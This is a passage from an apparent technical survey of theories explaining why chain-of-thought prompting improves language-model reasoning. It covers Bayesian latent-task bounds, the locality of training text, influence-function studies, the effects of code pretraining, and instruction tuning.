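The gain in accuracy is the rise in the posterior multiplied by the difference in accuracy between replies with steps and replies without them, here 0.86 × 45 percentage points, or about 39 points. The phrase can make steps more likely even on a task where they don't help or where they lower accuracy, which would explain why text-davinci-002 also wrote steps on CommonsenseQA and did worse there. The theory takes the difference in accuracy as given. One possible source of that difference is limits on what a model can compute before it answers.

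On this view, the model's steps should be about as sound as those in the worked solutions it learned from. The model should also copy the mistakes that are typical of such text.

Each word the model writes also adds evidence about which kind of text it is continuing. If its first sentence is 50 times as likely in a worked solution as in an answer key, the odds rise from 22 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1, and the model is very likely to continue the working. Even without an instruction, a sampled reply in this example would begin with working one time in ten. Examples with bare answers shift the odds toward an answer key, which fits the sharp drop in long replies that Ariel and colleagues found after five such examples.

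### What each worked example adds

Most theorems in this field are about examples in the prompt, which narrow down the latent task. Jiao and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "German", "wise" or "a physicist". After a list that calls Tesla an inventor, Newton a mathematician and Curie a chemist, a profession is by far the most likely continuation.

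A worked solution is more complicated because its author does different things at different points. Tutunov and colleagues include this in their model of how text is produced. Each document has a context, such as arithmetic or computer code. The context leads to an intention, which leads to a message, such as the statement of a problem. Every later intention depends on the context and on all the earlier intentions and messages, but each message depends only on its own intention. Suppose Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The intentions might be to note the first five balls, work out that the cans hold six, and add the two numbers. Each step can therefore use the results of earlier ones, while the context keeps the steps in one line of argument.

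Tutunov and colleagues define the ambiguity ε of a text as the probability that remains, after reading it, that its context or intentions were something other than the true ones. Let x₀ be the question, Z₁ to Z_N the worked examples, c* the true context, and q the distribution of real text. They prove that for any chain of steps,

|p_model(steps | x₀, Z₁, …, Z_N) − q(steps | x₀, c*)| ≤ 2 · ε(x₀)/(1 − ε(x₀)) · ∏ₖ ε(Zₖ)/(1 − ε(Zₖ)).

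The proof assumes that the model reproduces q exactly, so its probability for the steps is an average over all contexts. The proof then compares the weight of the wrong contexts with that of the true one. Once the context is fixed, the examples are independent of one another and of the question, so the relative weight of the wrong contexts is at most a product, with one factor for the question and one for each example. If every example has an ambiguity of at most δ, which must be below one half, each example multiplies the bound by at most ρ = δ/(1 − δ), and the bound shrinks as ρᴺ, where N is the number of examples. For a question with an ambiguity of 0.5 and examples with an ambiguity of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 after one example and below 0.01 after four.

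The theorem also assumes that all contexts are equally common in the training text. If they are not, each example multiplies the bound by a further factor γ, the largest ratio between the prior of the true context and that of any other. With γ = 9, examples shrink the bound only if their ambiguity is below 0.1. Tutunov and colleagues show that ambiguous examples can still work if they become clearer as they get longer, and suggest splitting an ambiguous solution into finer steps.

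They ask in their paper's title why models generate "correct" chains of thought. In the theorem, a chain is correct if real text would contain it in that context. If such text often contains mistakes, a model that matches it perfectly will make them too.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, also find that the error falls exponentially with the number of examples. One of their tasks is to double a country's telephone code, so the United States (code 1) gives 2 and Japan (code 81) gives 162. GPT-3.5 solved the Japanese case after two examples that included the code as a step, but failed when the examples gave only the answers.

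In their theory, each example consists of a question z₀ followed by H steps, the last of which is the answer. They prove that a model with enough capacity and unlimited training data predicts by averaging over latent tasks:

p(answer | prompt) = ∫ P(answer | z₀, θ) · π(θ | prompt) dθ,

where π is the posterior. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. The error that remains because the prompt doesn't fully identify the task is the prompting error. When the number of possible tasks is finite, then with probability at least 1 − f,

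prompting error ≤ constant · H · b · W · e^(−λn) / (f · √π(θ*)).

Here n is the number of examples, W the number of wrong tasks, π(θ*) the prior of the true task, and b a limit on how far the trained model's log-probabilities differ from the true ones. The separation λ measures how different the true task's solutions are from those of the most similar wrong task, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Tasks that reach the same answers by different routes, as Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics do, don't count as wrong. Roughly, each example cuts the relative likelihood of a wrong task by a factor of at least e^λ. If λ is 0.5, offsetting a thousandfold increase in the number of wrong tasks takes about 14 more examples. The eight examples that Wei and colleagues used would guarantee a small error only if there were few wrong tasks or they were easy to tell apart from the true one.

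Hu and colleagues checked the rate by training small transformers from scratch to learn random decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the prompt. As the theorem predicts, the logarithm of the error fell in a straight line for about the first 65 examples on the trees and the first 20 on the networks. It then leveled off because the models were imperfect.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, averaged over all tasks, worked examples do at least as well as the same examples without the steps, because the steps reveal more about the task. This benefit is separate from the extra computation that steps allow. But it depends on steps that the user supplies, and a prompt with only an instruction contains none, so this part of the theory can't explain the gain that Kojima and colleagues measured.

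The average result doesn't hold for every task. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 equations such as Paris + Beijing = 118, in which each city stands for its longitude. GPT-4 solved 59.5% of them after ten examples that gave only the answer, and 81.5% after ten that showed full working. It solved 2.5% when the working in the examples consisted of true but irrelevant demographic facts about the cities. In many of the failures, it used the demographic figures in its calculation. As this view would suggest, it continued the kind of working in the prompt even though that working was useless.

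### How much training the proofs require

Xie and colleagues' result depends on strong assumptions. Their training text came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes in which an unseen state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely. They also assumed unlimited examples in the prompt and a model that had learned the text distribution perfectly. Later theorems don't require unlimited examples, but Tutunov and colleagues still assume perfect learning. They justify this with an earlier proof that a large enough model approaches the true distribution as its training data grow without limit. Jiao and colleagues reply that it is hard to verify that a real model has come close to the true distribution.

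Hu and colleagues treat imperfect learning as a separate source of error, the pretraining error. The total error is at most the sum of the prompting error and the pretraining error, and adding examples to the prompt reduces only the first. They also calculate how much training is enough to reach a given accuracy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 16 times as many training documents, and a task ten times rarer in training takes 10,000 times as many. The network's depth also has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps in a solution.

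These figures are sufficient, but smaller ones may also be enough. The proof assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters. It also requires every possible next step to have at least some minimum probability, whatever the task and whatever came before. Other theories make similar assumptions, which prevent a single unlikely word from ruling out the true task.

Jiao and colleagues prove a learning guarantee of their own, for a one-layer transformer wide enough to store every possible text. If the vocabulary has V tokens, documents have at most n tokens, the reply has r tokens and there are N training documents, the main part of the error is of order

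V^(n+2) · r / (Nn)^(1/4).

For documents of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound falls below one only when the training text exceeds 10²²⁵ tokens, ignoring constants. Jiao and colleagues avoid a premise that is hard to verify, but their guarantee requires more text than any real training set could contain. Real models learn from far less, presumably because language has regularities that this proof does not use.

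### Subtasks that never meet in training

Jiao and colleagues object that Hu and colleagues assume step-like training data. They are right, and the version of the theory published in July 2026 still makes this assumption. In the theory, every training document is a list of worked solutions to a single task, all with the same number of steps. A model trained only on these documents has never seen a question followed directly by its answer, so it will begin with a step whatever the prompt contains. The theory can partly account for whether the steps are sound, since real training text does include worked solutions, but it can't explain why a model writes steps when it could have answered at once.

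Jiao and colleagues take the opposite extreme and assume that each training document follows a single simple task from beginning to end, while a reasoning problem requires the model to switch between tasks. For instance, a worked example might say that Bob has four boxes of five chocolates and gives away two of the chocolates. Solving it means multiplying to get 20, subtracting to get 18, and then stating the answer. The model has learned each of these subtasks separately but has never seen them in one document. After an example like this, it has to work out how much Alice has left from $20 after buying three books at $5 each.

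Their main theorem limits the distance between what the model writes and what the right sequence of subtasks θ* would produce:

|p_model(y | prompt) − q̃(y | x, θ*)| ≤ pretraining error + rφ + MΔ + C · (e^(2nφ) · c₁ · ε)^(mK).

In this formula, q̃ is the distribution for reasoning problems, as opposed to training text. The quantity φ measures how much the text before a separator, such as the end of an example, still affects the text after it. The imbalance c₁ limits how much more common one possible subtask, or sequence of subtasks, can be than another. The ambiguity ε is the odds against the most likely subtask at the least clear step. The number of worked examples is m. Any two sequences of subtasks that could have produced the prompt differ in more than K steps.

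Jiao and colleagues attribute the advantage of worked examples to the exponent mK. In their corresponding theorem for examples that give only answers, the exponent is m. With four worked examples and K = 3, the ambiguity enters the bound to the twelfth power instead of the fourth. Intuitively, someone who misreads the method of a worked solution has to misread several of its steps, and could notice the mistake at each one.

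However, the term MΔ makes the bound uninformative in the case the theorem is meant for. Δ adds up the differences between how frequent each sequence of subtasks is in reasoning problems and in training text, over all the sequences that could have produced the prompt. Sequences that switch between subtasks never occur in the training text, so each one adds its full frequency in reasoning problems to Δ. M is at least one divided by the probability of the prompt, which might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for a prompt of several sentences. If the switching sequences had a combined frequency of one in a million, MΔ would then be at least 10⁴⁴, but the bound is on the difference between two probabilities, which can never be more than one.

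The constant C causes a similar problem because it grows by a factor of 1/c₂ with every example, where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of an example's question given its task. This factor is enormous for a question of ordinary length, and the examples have to be clear enough to outweigh it.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish that models can combine subtasks they have never seen together. Its last term still plausibly explains why worked examples identify a method better than bare answers do. Ordinary text also lies between the two extremes. It contains some complete solutions and many passages that connect only neighboring steps, and other theories start from those passages.

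### Whether models weigh evidence like this

Some evidence suggests that real models don't treat examples as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. Falck, Wang and Holmes raised this objection, which is described by Hu and colleagues and in *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior probabilities for statistical models. If the examples could equally well have come in any order, a Bayesian predictor's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example. GPT-3.5 and other commercial models violated this condition, called the martingale property, in synthetic experiments. Hu and colleagues put the objection more simply, saying that a model isn't Bayesian if changing the order of the examples changes its prediction a lot.

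They reply that their theorems assume training text generated by their latent-variable model, and that the text used to train commercial models may be different. If so, the theorems may not apply to those models. Another reply follows from a more general version of their theory, in which the order of examples can matter. People often list familiar examples first, so a list of animals might begin with cats and dogs and reach meerkats only later. The averaging formula still holds for such text, and order should affect the predictions of a model that has learned it well. The models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were also sensitive to order, and sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

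The objection is weaker against the explanation of an instruction given without examples, because there are no examples to reorder. That explanation requires only that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in text. Some theories go further and describe a mechanism. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) covers work which concludes that transformers imitate a Bayesian predictor. Hu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, attention gives the same estimate as Bayesian averaging up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. So a transformer could do this kind of averaging, but the proof doesn't show that trained language models do.

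### What is left when the prompt has no examples

Tutunov and colleagues write down the case where an instruction follows a question but do not pursue it, though their mathematics does not rule it out. The table shows what each theory guarantees when the prompt contains no examples.

| Theory | Latent variable | Training text it assumes | Guarantee without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One concept per document | A mixture of hidden Markov models | None, since the proof needs unlimited examples |
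| Tutunov and colleagues | A context and changing intentions | Many kinds of text, perfectly learned | Error at most 2ε(x₀)/(1 − ε(x₀)) |
| Hu and colleagues | One task with a fixed number of steps | Only lists of worked solutions | No reduction in error, since e^(−λn) equals 1 |
| Jiao and colleagues | One task per training document, a sequence of tasks per solution | Documents that never switch tasks | Error at most the pretraining error plus the prompt's ambiguity |

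The guarantee from Tutunov and colleagues becomes useful if x₀ includes the instruction and leaves little ambiguity. With an ambiguity of 0.04, the error would be at most about 0.08. But this assumes that the instruction has made the context almost certain, which is what needs explaining.

Hu and colleagues build all their prompts from worked examples and a question, and don't analyze instructions. Their comparison of worked examples with examples that give only answers formally includes the case of no examples, but then both prompts are the same question.

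Jiao and colleagues come closest, because their theorem for prompts without examples applies to any prompt, including one that ends with an instruction. But it measures how certain the most likely task is, regardless of which task that is. In the invented example, the ambiguity is 0.1 before the phrase and 0.04 after it. Both values are low, but the most likely kind of text has changed from an answer key to a worked solution, and the theorem does not describe that change.

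They also prove that adding text to a prompt can't increase its ambiguity on average, as long as the addition is typical of what would naturally follow. Their proof for a particular addition also requires that the most likely task stay the same and that the added text fit that task at least as well as any other. An instruction that turns a bare answer into a worked solution meets neither condition. A weaker phrase, only nine times as likely in worked solutions as in answer keys, would make the two kinds of text equally probable and raise the ambiguity from 0.1 to 0.5.

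### A theorem for the bare instruction

None of these papers proves that an instruction on its own makes a model start writing steps. The core of such a theorem would be simple. Let r be the odds that a worked solution follows the question rather than a bare answer, and let L be how many times more likely the instruction is in worked solutions than in answer keys. If these are the only two kinds of text, Bayes' rule gives

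p_model(worked solution | question, instruction) ≥ rL/(1 + rL) − ζ,

where ζ is the model's error at this particular prompt. With the invented figures, r is 1/9 and L is 200, so the probability is at least 0.96 − ζ. The hard part is to show that r and L are large enough in real text and that ζ is small in real models.

Researchers would have to measure r and L independently of what the model does. Otherwise they could explain any result afterward by supposing that the training text contained the right kind of document. They would need a definition of a worked solution that doesn't refer to the model's replies, and access to the training text so that they could count how often the phrase occurs in each kind of document. They could also test the theory by training models on texts that differ only in these frequencies. Doubling L should double the odds of a worked solution. The calculation would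 also have to work for differently worded instructions, including ones that never occur in the training text.

Training minimizes the average error over all text, so it is also difficult to guarantee a small error on one particular prompt. If questions followed by such an instruction make up one millionth of the text, a model can be badly wrong about all of them with little effect on its average error. The training text may not contain the user's question, with or without the instruction. In that case, the model must have learned something about the instruction that carries over to new questions.

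Guarantees that improve with prompt length are of limited use here. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* gives an error bound of log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that produced the text and τ is the length of the context. With 1,000 components, the bound is 0.007 for a context of 1,000 tokens but 0.12 for one of 60 tokens, which is about the length of a short word problem with an instruction.

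The theorem would also have to account for where the instruction appears in the prompt. At the start of the answer, as in Kojima and colleagues' experiment, the phrase could open a worked solution. In a user's message, the relevant text is requests and the replies to them. A model trained only on ordinary text might follow such a request with another exam question, a possibility that the inequality leaves out. The values of r and L for requests and replies come largely from later training and may be very different from those in books and web pages, even for the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

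Finally, a worked solution has to use the right method, which the model has to infer from the question. Suppose the prompt makes a worked solution 96% likely, and the right method is 80% likely given a worked solution. The chance of getting both is then about 77%, so the bound from Jiao and colleagues has to allow for an ambiguity of 0.23. Worked solutions also vary in quality, and the phrase might be as common in students' failed attempts as in teachers' explanations. If a question needs a combination of steps that the training text never contained, the model may identify the right kind of text but still be unable to continue it correctly.

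## The view that ordinary text teaches models to connect steps

Training text rarely contains a full solution to a new problem, but it often contains each connection the solution needs. An encyclopedia article about France usually names the capital, and an article about Paris usually describes the city's climate, but the article about France seldom mentions the weather in Paris. A model trained on these articles may do badly if asked directly about the climate of France's capital. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can then describe the climate of Paris, which appeared many times in its training text.

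The example comes from Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), who argue in *Why think step by step?* that chain of thought works because text is local, meaning that closely related facts appear together and distantly related ones do not. This explains why steps help. It also partly explains why they are sound, because each step only has to connect two things that the training text already connects.

### A chain seen only in pieces

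Let A, B and C be three variables, each either true (1) or false (0). A affects B, and B affects C, but once B is known, A gives no further information about C. A is true half the time. B is true with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. C is true with probability 0.9 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false. The training text contains many records of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C.

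If A is true, a model that goes through B can calculate

P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

The model was not trained on A and C together, so when it answers directly, it uses how often C is true overall. B is true half the time, so this base rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Writing down B lets the model use two probabilities it had already learned, without adding any new information.

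Each written chain contains a single value of B. In nine chains out of ten, the model writes that B is true and gives C a probability of 0.9. In the rest, it writes that B is false and gives C a probability of 0.2, so the probability of C comes to 0.83 only when averaged over many chains.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a general result for chains of any length. Their learner q minimizes

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q),

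where H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q over text drawn from the distribution named first. The distribution p is the training text, which contains only neighboring pairs. The distribution u is uniform, so the second term pulls the learner toward treating all values as equally likely. For two neighbors, the best q is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For two variables that never appear together, only the uniform term has any effect, and the direct guess is 0.5 when there are two possible values. Going through the variables in between gives, on average,

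λ · (true probability) + (1 − λ) · (uniform probability), with λ between 0 and 1,

so the remaining error is 1 − λ times the error of the direct guess.

The proof also requires a condition that the example above doesn't meet. The probabilities of each value of a variable must add up to one across the values of the variable before it, but for C they add up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Prystawski and colleagues note that they can relax this condition if the learner falls back on base rates instead of uniform probabilities. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.9 to the truth and 0.1 to the base rate for each pair of neighbors. Estimating through B then gives 0.81 × 0.83 + 0.19 × 0.55 ≈ 0.78, an error of about 0.05, while the direct guess is off by 0.28. The advantage shrinks with distance because the weight on the truth is multiplied by 0.9 at every link. After ten links that weight is about 0.35, so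 the estimate is again mostly the base rate.

### Networks of a hundred variables

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on transformers using Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables joined by arrows. Each variable depends directly only on those with arrows into it. Each network had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1, and 100 randomly placed arrows. For each of ten networks, they trained a small model of about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million short strings. Each string named a target variable, then listed variables and their values in random order, as in "X17=0", with the target last.

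Each string was local, covering a central variable and its neighbors out to a randomly chosen distance, with a fifth of the variables left out at random. The researchers also picked 25 pairs of variables in each network that were strongly related but not directly connected, and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same string. They then gave the model the value of one variable and compared the probability it assigned to the other with the true probability.

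They obtained this probability in four ways. For direct prediction, they wrote the target's name immediately after the known value. For scaffolded generation, they supplied the names of the variables that link the two, in order, and the model filled in the values. In free generation, the model chose which variables to write and continued until it wrote the target's name. As a control, they had the model fill in the same number of irrelevant variables. For the last three methods, they averaged the probability over ten chains.

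After local training, free and scaffolded generation were almost equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables gave no comparable benefit, although it added as many tokens as generating relevant ones, so extra computation can't account for the gain in this experiment. Direct prediction was already close to perfect for pairs that had appeared together in training, so steps were unnecessary. This may partly explain why Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common-sense questions, since a toy car and a child's room often appear in the same text.

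When the training strings contained nearly all the variables, and so lacked locality, models did about as well without steps as with them. In another control, the strings grouped variables according to a different network. The variables that appeared together were mostly only weakly related, so these models had no reliable steps to combine.

The kind of locality also affected which steps the model chose. After local training, 70% of the free chains contained variables that together carried all the influence of the known variable on the target. After training on the wrong groupings, only 34% did. This is some of the best evidence that training text can make both a model's choice of steps and their content sensible. Local training with free generation also needed less data, reaching its final accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete strings, including the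 test pairs, needed about 650 million to match that accuracy by direct prediction.

Two details of the results limit the comparison with an ordinary chatbot. First, with one or two chains, the estimates with steps were worse than direct prediction, because a single wrong value could throw them far off. They became better only with more than three chains, and a chatbot user normally sees one. Second, direct guesses did not fall to the base rate as completely as in the example with A, B and C. After training on the wrong groupings, their average squared difference from the base rate was under 0.03. After local training it was about 0.12, nearly as large as the 0.13 for scaffolded generation, so the locally trained models had learned a good deal about distant pairs without writing out any steps.

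### Which documents influence a chain of thought

Real training text is not a list of variables, and checking whether large models learn to reason from it in this way requires tracing their replies back to documents. The obvious method is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but this is far too expensive. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the change with influence functions instead:

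influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f measures how probable the reply is, and L is the model's loss on the document. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the researchers had to approximate it. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability of the reply by 1.

They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical questions. One arithmetic prompt contained the problem (7 − 4) * 7 and the instruction "Think step-by-step". The other mathematical tasks were finding the slope between two points and solving linear equations.

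Documents that strongly influenced one slope question tended to strongly influence other slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern. The models also depended less on any single document when they reasoned than when they answered factual questions. For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among that question's 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. Ruis and colleagues found the answer to a reasoning question there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of a step, but those documents had little influence.

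The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that gives the procedure in code or mathematics, such as a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). This supports a broader version of the locality theory. In the Bayesian networks, a model reuses a connection between two particular variables, but here it seems to reuse a procedure with numbers that may never have appeared together.

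The evidence has gaps. The sample covered only a small part of the training text, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. The shared influence appeared only among problems of the same type, and some of it came from the formatting of the steps. Each score also covers a whole reply, so it can't separate documents that taught the model to subtract from documents that made it begin with "First, let's evaluate the expression" instead of "21".

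Ruis and colleagues also left out the instruction-tuning data, even though tuned models wrote the replies. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to instruction tuning, using a Llama model tuned on mathematics and programming examples. The examples that helped most with mathematics were mostly mathematical, but programming examples contributed too.

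### Code as a source of steps

Computer code is a plausible source of written reasoning, because a program breaks a task into small operations, names the intermediate results and uses them a few lines later. In the rankings of Ruis and colleagues, documents from most code sources appeared near the top about twice as often as chance would predict, and documents from the question-and-answer site StackExchange ten times as often. Code was similarly common among the documents that made the replies less likely, so it could raise or lower the likelihood of a reply.

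The idea goes back to 2022, when Fu and Khot suggested that training on code was partly responsible for the chain-of-thought ability of the GPT-3 models whose names end in 002. One of these was text-davinci-002, the main model in Kojima and colleagues' study. Fu and Khot were guessing, because OpenAI had not published the training data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out that comparing finished models can't show whether code is responsible, because the models usually differ in other ways too. In an early experiment that seemed to confirm the idea, the model trained with code was also trained on more data overall, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion for the model trained without it.

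Petty and colleagues trained models of 374 million parameters each on mixtures with up to 90% code. In one series they replaced ordinary text with code, and in the other they added code while keeping the amount of text the same. Models trained on more code did better at arithmetic and at tasks with a formal output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but could do worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

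Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, found a wider benefit from training on code. They trained 64 models with between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. At 470 million parameters, a model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8% better in relative terms on natural-language reasoning than one trained only on text. But a fifth of their code data was markup such as HTML and Markdown, which often contains ordinary writing. Their reasoning tests also used tasks like question answering and sentence completion, which didn't require the models to write out solutions.

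The largest experiment suggests that explanation helps more than code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a training set of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code from text that mixes code with explanations. They then replaced only the pure code with more of everything else. The model trained with pure code was much better at programming, but scored 14% lower on average in mathematics. The difference was negligible on GSM8K and 47% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. For mathematics, then, pure code was less useful than the text that replaced it. This doesn't show that code damages reasoning, because the model without pure code was also trained on more mathematics.

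In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of mathematics constant but replaced some of it with mathematical text that a classifier had selected for its code-like structure. Average mathematics scores rose by 18%. Scores rose by 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 48% on OlympiadBench, but fell by 6% on GSM8K. The selected texts averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 3.4 in the MATH collection, but they were also five times as long, so structure may not be the only cause.

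Smaller studies also suggest that the type of code matters. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) finds that the structure of code matters more than its quantity when developers finetune a model for reasoning, and that code can be too complex. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a larger share of code raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others, and results from small models didn't always hold for larger ones. All of these studies measured scores, which could rise because the steps improved or because the direct answers did. None measured whether models became more likely to write steps.

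A model also has to combine the steps it has learned, but in Jiao and colleagues' theory the training text has no examples of how to do this. Some newer results make this less of a problem. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that when different sources of artificial training data share a mechanism, next-token prediction is enough to produce internal components that the model can reuse and combine. Models finetuned on invented algorithms in Python alone could apply them in other programming languages. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract data, which have structure but no meaning, improved later training on language, code and mathematics. Both findings suggest that models can learn operations separately from the subjects they apply them to.

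### Broad training and repeated rules

Several theories from 2026 ask when learned steps stay reliable over a long chain. In their June paper, Takanami and Pehlevan consider a model trained to estimate the weights of a linear rule in one go. At test time, it applies the same update again and again to its own estimate. Whether this helps depends on τ and α, again the numbers of training tasks and example points per dimension of the problem. If the training examples contain no noise and α is greater than 1, the threshold simplifies to

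τ_c = 1 + (α + 3) / (α(α − 1)).

With 100 dimensions and 200 example points, the model needs more than 350 training tasks. With 400 example points, about 160 are enough. When the model has trained on enough tasks, every further step brings the estimate closer to the truth. With too few, steps help at first and then make the estimate worse, because each one repeats the flaws in the learned update. If there are fewer example points than dimensions, even a well-trained model's error levels off above zero, because more steps can't recover information missing from the prompt.

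In Takanami and Pehlevan's November model, longer training chains can make up for a lack of tasks. With 100 dimensions and at least 100 example points, training requires more than 100 tasks if each chain has two steps, but only more than 25 if each has five. When example points are plentiful but there is too little training on steps, the model learns to correct its estimate in only some directions. In the others, it adds to the error at every step and never removes it.

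These results fit the locality theory in one respect: long chains are only as good as the rule for a single step, and that rule depends on the breadth of the training data. But the models repeat one rule throughout, and most word problems require several different ones. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, examine how much this matters. Their reasoner passes through T steps among k possible states, and learns the rules by counting what happened in n examples in the prompt. Examples without steps show only the start and the end. The number needed to find the most likely answer is then of order

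n ≈ log(k/δ) / (μ · Δ²),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, μ is the frequency of the rarest starting state, and Δ is the margin by which the right final state is more likely than any other.

Examples with steps let the reasoner use the margin at each step, which is often larger than the margin for the final answer. Suppose there are two states and every step keeps the current one with probability 0.8. The margin for one step is 0.6, but after four steps it is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The number of examples needed depends on the inverse square of the margin, so the smaller margin alone means that learning from bare answers takes about 21 times as many examples. If all T steps follow the same rule, each example also shows that rule T times, and the number needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If the rules differ, this saving disappears, and learning from steps can require more examples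 than learning from bare answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a language model with questions about the largest cities in the largest American states. Worked examples helped more when both rankings used population or both used area than when the question mixed the two. They still helped in the mixed case and in most of the other tests, so a shared rule increases the benefit but isn't necessary for it. The theory also depends on worked examples in the prompt, so it does little to explain why an instruction alone can produce step-by-step reasoning.

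### What makes the steps begin in these models

A common objection to theories of this kind is that the experimenter decides that the model will produce steps. If so, the theories can explain why the steps are sound and why they help, but not why an instruction makes a model produce them. The table shows how far this objection holds.

| Model | What makes the steps appear | Counterpart of an instruction |
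|---|---|---|
| Prystawski and colleagues, scaffolded generation | The researchers write the variable names | None |
| Prystawski and colleagues, free generation | Training strings that list variables before the target | None |
| Takanami and Pehlevan, both models | The researchers set the number of repetitions | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Worked examples in the prompt | None |
| *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* | The share of training strings that contain steps | None |

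The objection holds for instructions but only partly for the steps themselves. In free generation, the model wrote other variables before the target without being told to, although it could have written the target immediately. It did so because the target always came last in its training strings, usually after several other variables. A model trained on a mixture of such strings and bare answers would have had to produce one or the other.

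*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies whether a model writes out steps or answers directly. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers trained small transformers to find the parity of up to 50 bits. A share p of the training strings gave the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The models soon learned to write correct steps, but their direct answers stayed at chance. When the researchers sampled replies, the models wrote steps with probability p, so their accuracy was p + (1 − p)/2. Under greedy decoding, they wrote steps only if p was above about one third.

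The format of the strings explains this threshold. A string with steps begins by repeating the first bit, and a bare answer equals that bit half the time. Once the model has written that bit, it is more likely to continue than to stop only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p must be greater than one third. Here the frequency of steps in the training text determines whether the model starts writing them, with no instruction and no reward for correct answers.

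Locality might also affect whether a model writes steps or answers directly. If a question connects two things that rarely appear together, the training text has few examples of a direct answer and many passages that lead from one of them to something nearby. Models should then write steps more often for such questions. Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote more on harder questions, even when asked for only the answer. This is consistent with the prediction, but difficulty is not the same as distance in the training text.

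A small experiment could combine these ideas with the view that an instruction identifies the kind of text to continue. Researchers could train a model on local strings from a Bayesian network, where some strings give the target immediately and others list intermediate variables first. They would place a marker phrase mostly before the longer strings, then use it in a question about two variables that never appeared together in training. If the phrase made the model write the relevant intermediate variables, next-token training on local text would have produced both the response to an instruction and a sound chain that no training string contained.

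## The view that later training taught models to respond with steps

The simplest explanation is that current models write out steps when told to because developers have trained them extensively to do so. Since 2022, developers have fine-tuned models on requests to reason step by step, each paired with a response that does so. They have also used reinforcement learning to reward right answers, and have added reasoning written by other models to the text used to train base models.

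This view is compatible with the idea that an instruction tells the model which kind of text to continue. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but counts only the tokens of the response:

loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(tᵢⱼ | sᵢ, tᵢ₁, …, tᵢ,ⱼ₋₁),

where sᵢ is the i-th request and tᵢⱼ is the j-th token of its response. As with ordinary text, the model does best by matching the frequencies in its data, but here the developer sets them. If 98% of the tuning requests that contain the phrase have responses with steps, the model learns to begin with steps about 98% of the time.

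### Requests paired with worked responses

Very little of this data is enough. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tuned a 30-billion-parameter base model from Meta on more than 1,500 language tasks, with and without a small group of reasoning data sets. Every prompt in this group included an instruction to reason step by step, and every response contained some reasoning before the answer. The reasoning could be slight, as in the response to a question about how most people feel about a person they love, which was "we care about people we love", followed by the choice "care about".

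Iyer and colleagues kept two of the 14 reasoning data sets, GSM8K and StrategyQA, for testing. They scored the replies with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a reply's wording matches that of a reference solution.

| Share of reasoning data in the tuning mixture | Instruction only | Five worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 22.0 |
| 1% | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| 2% | 30.0 | 31.1 |
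| 4% | 30.5 | 30.8 |

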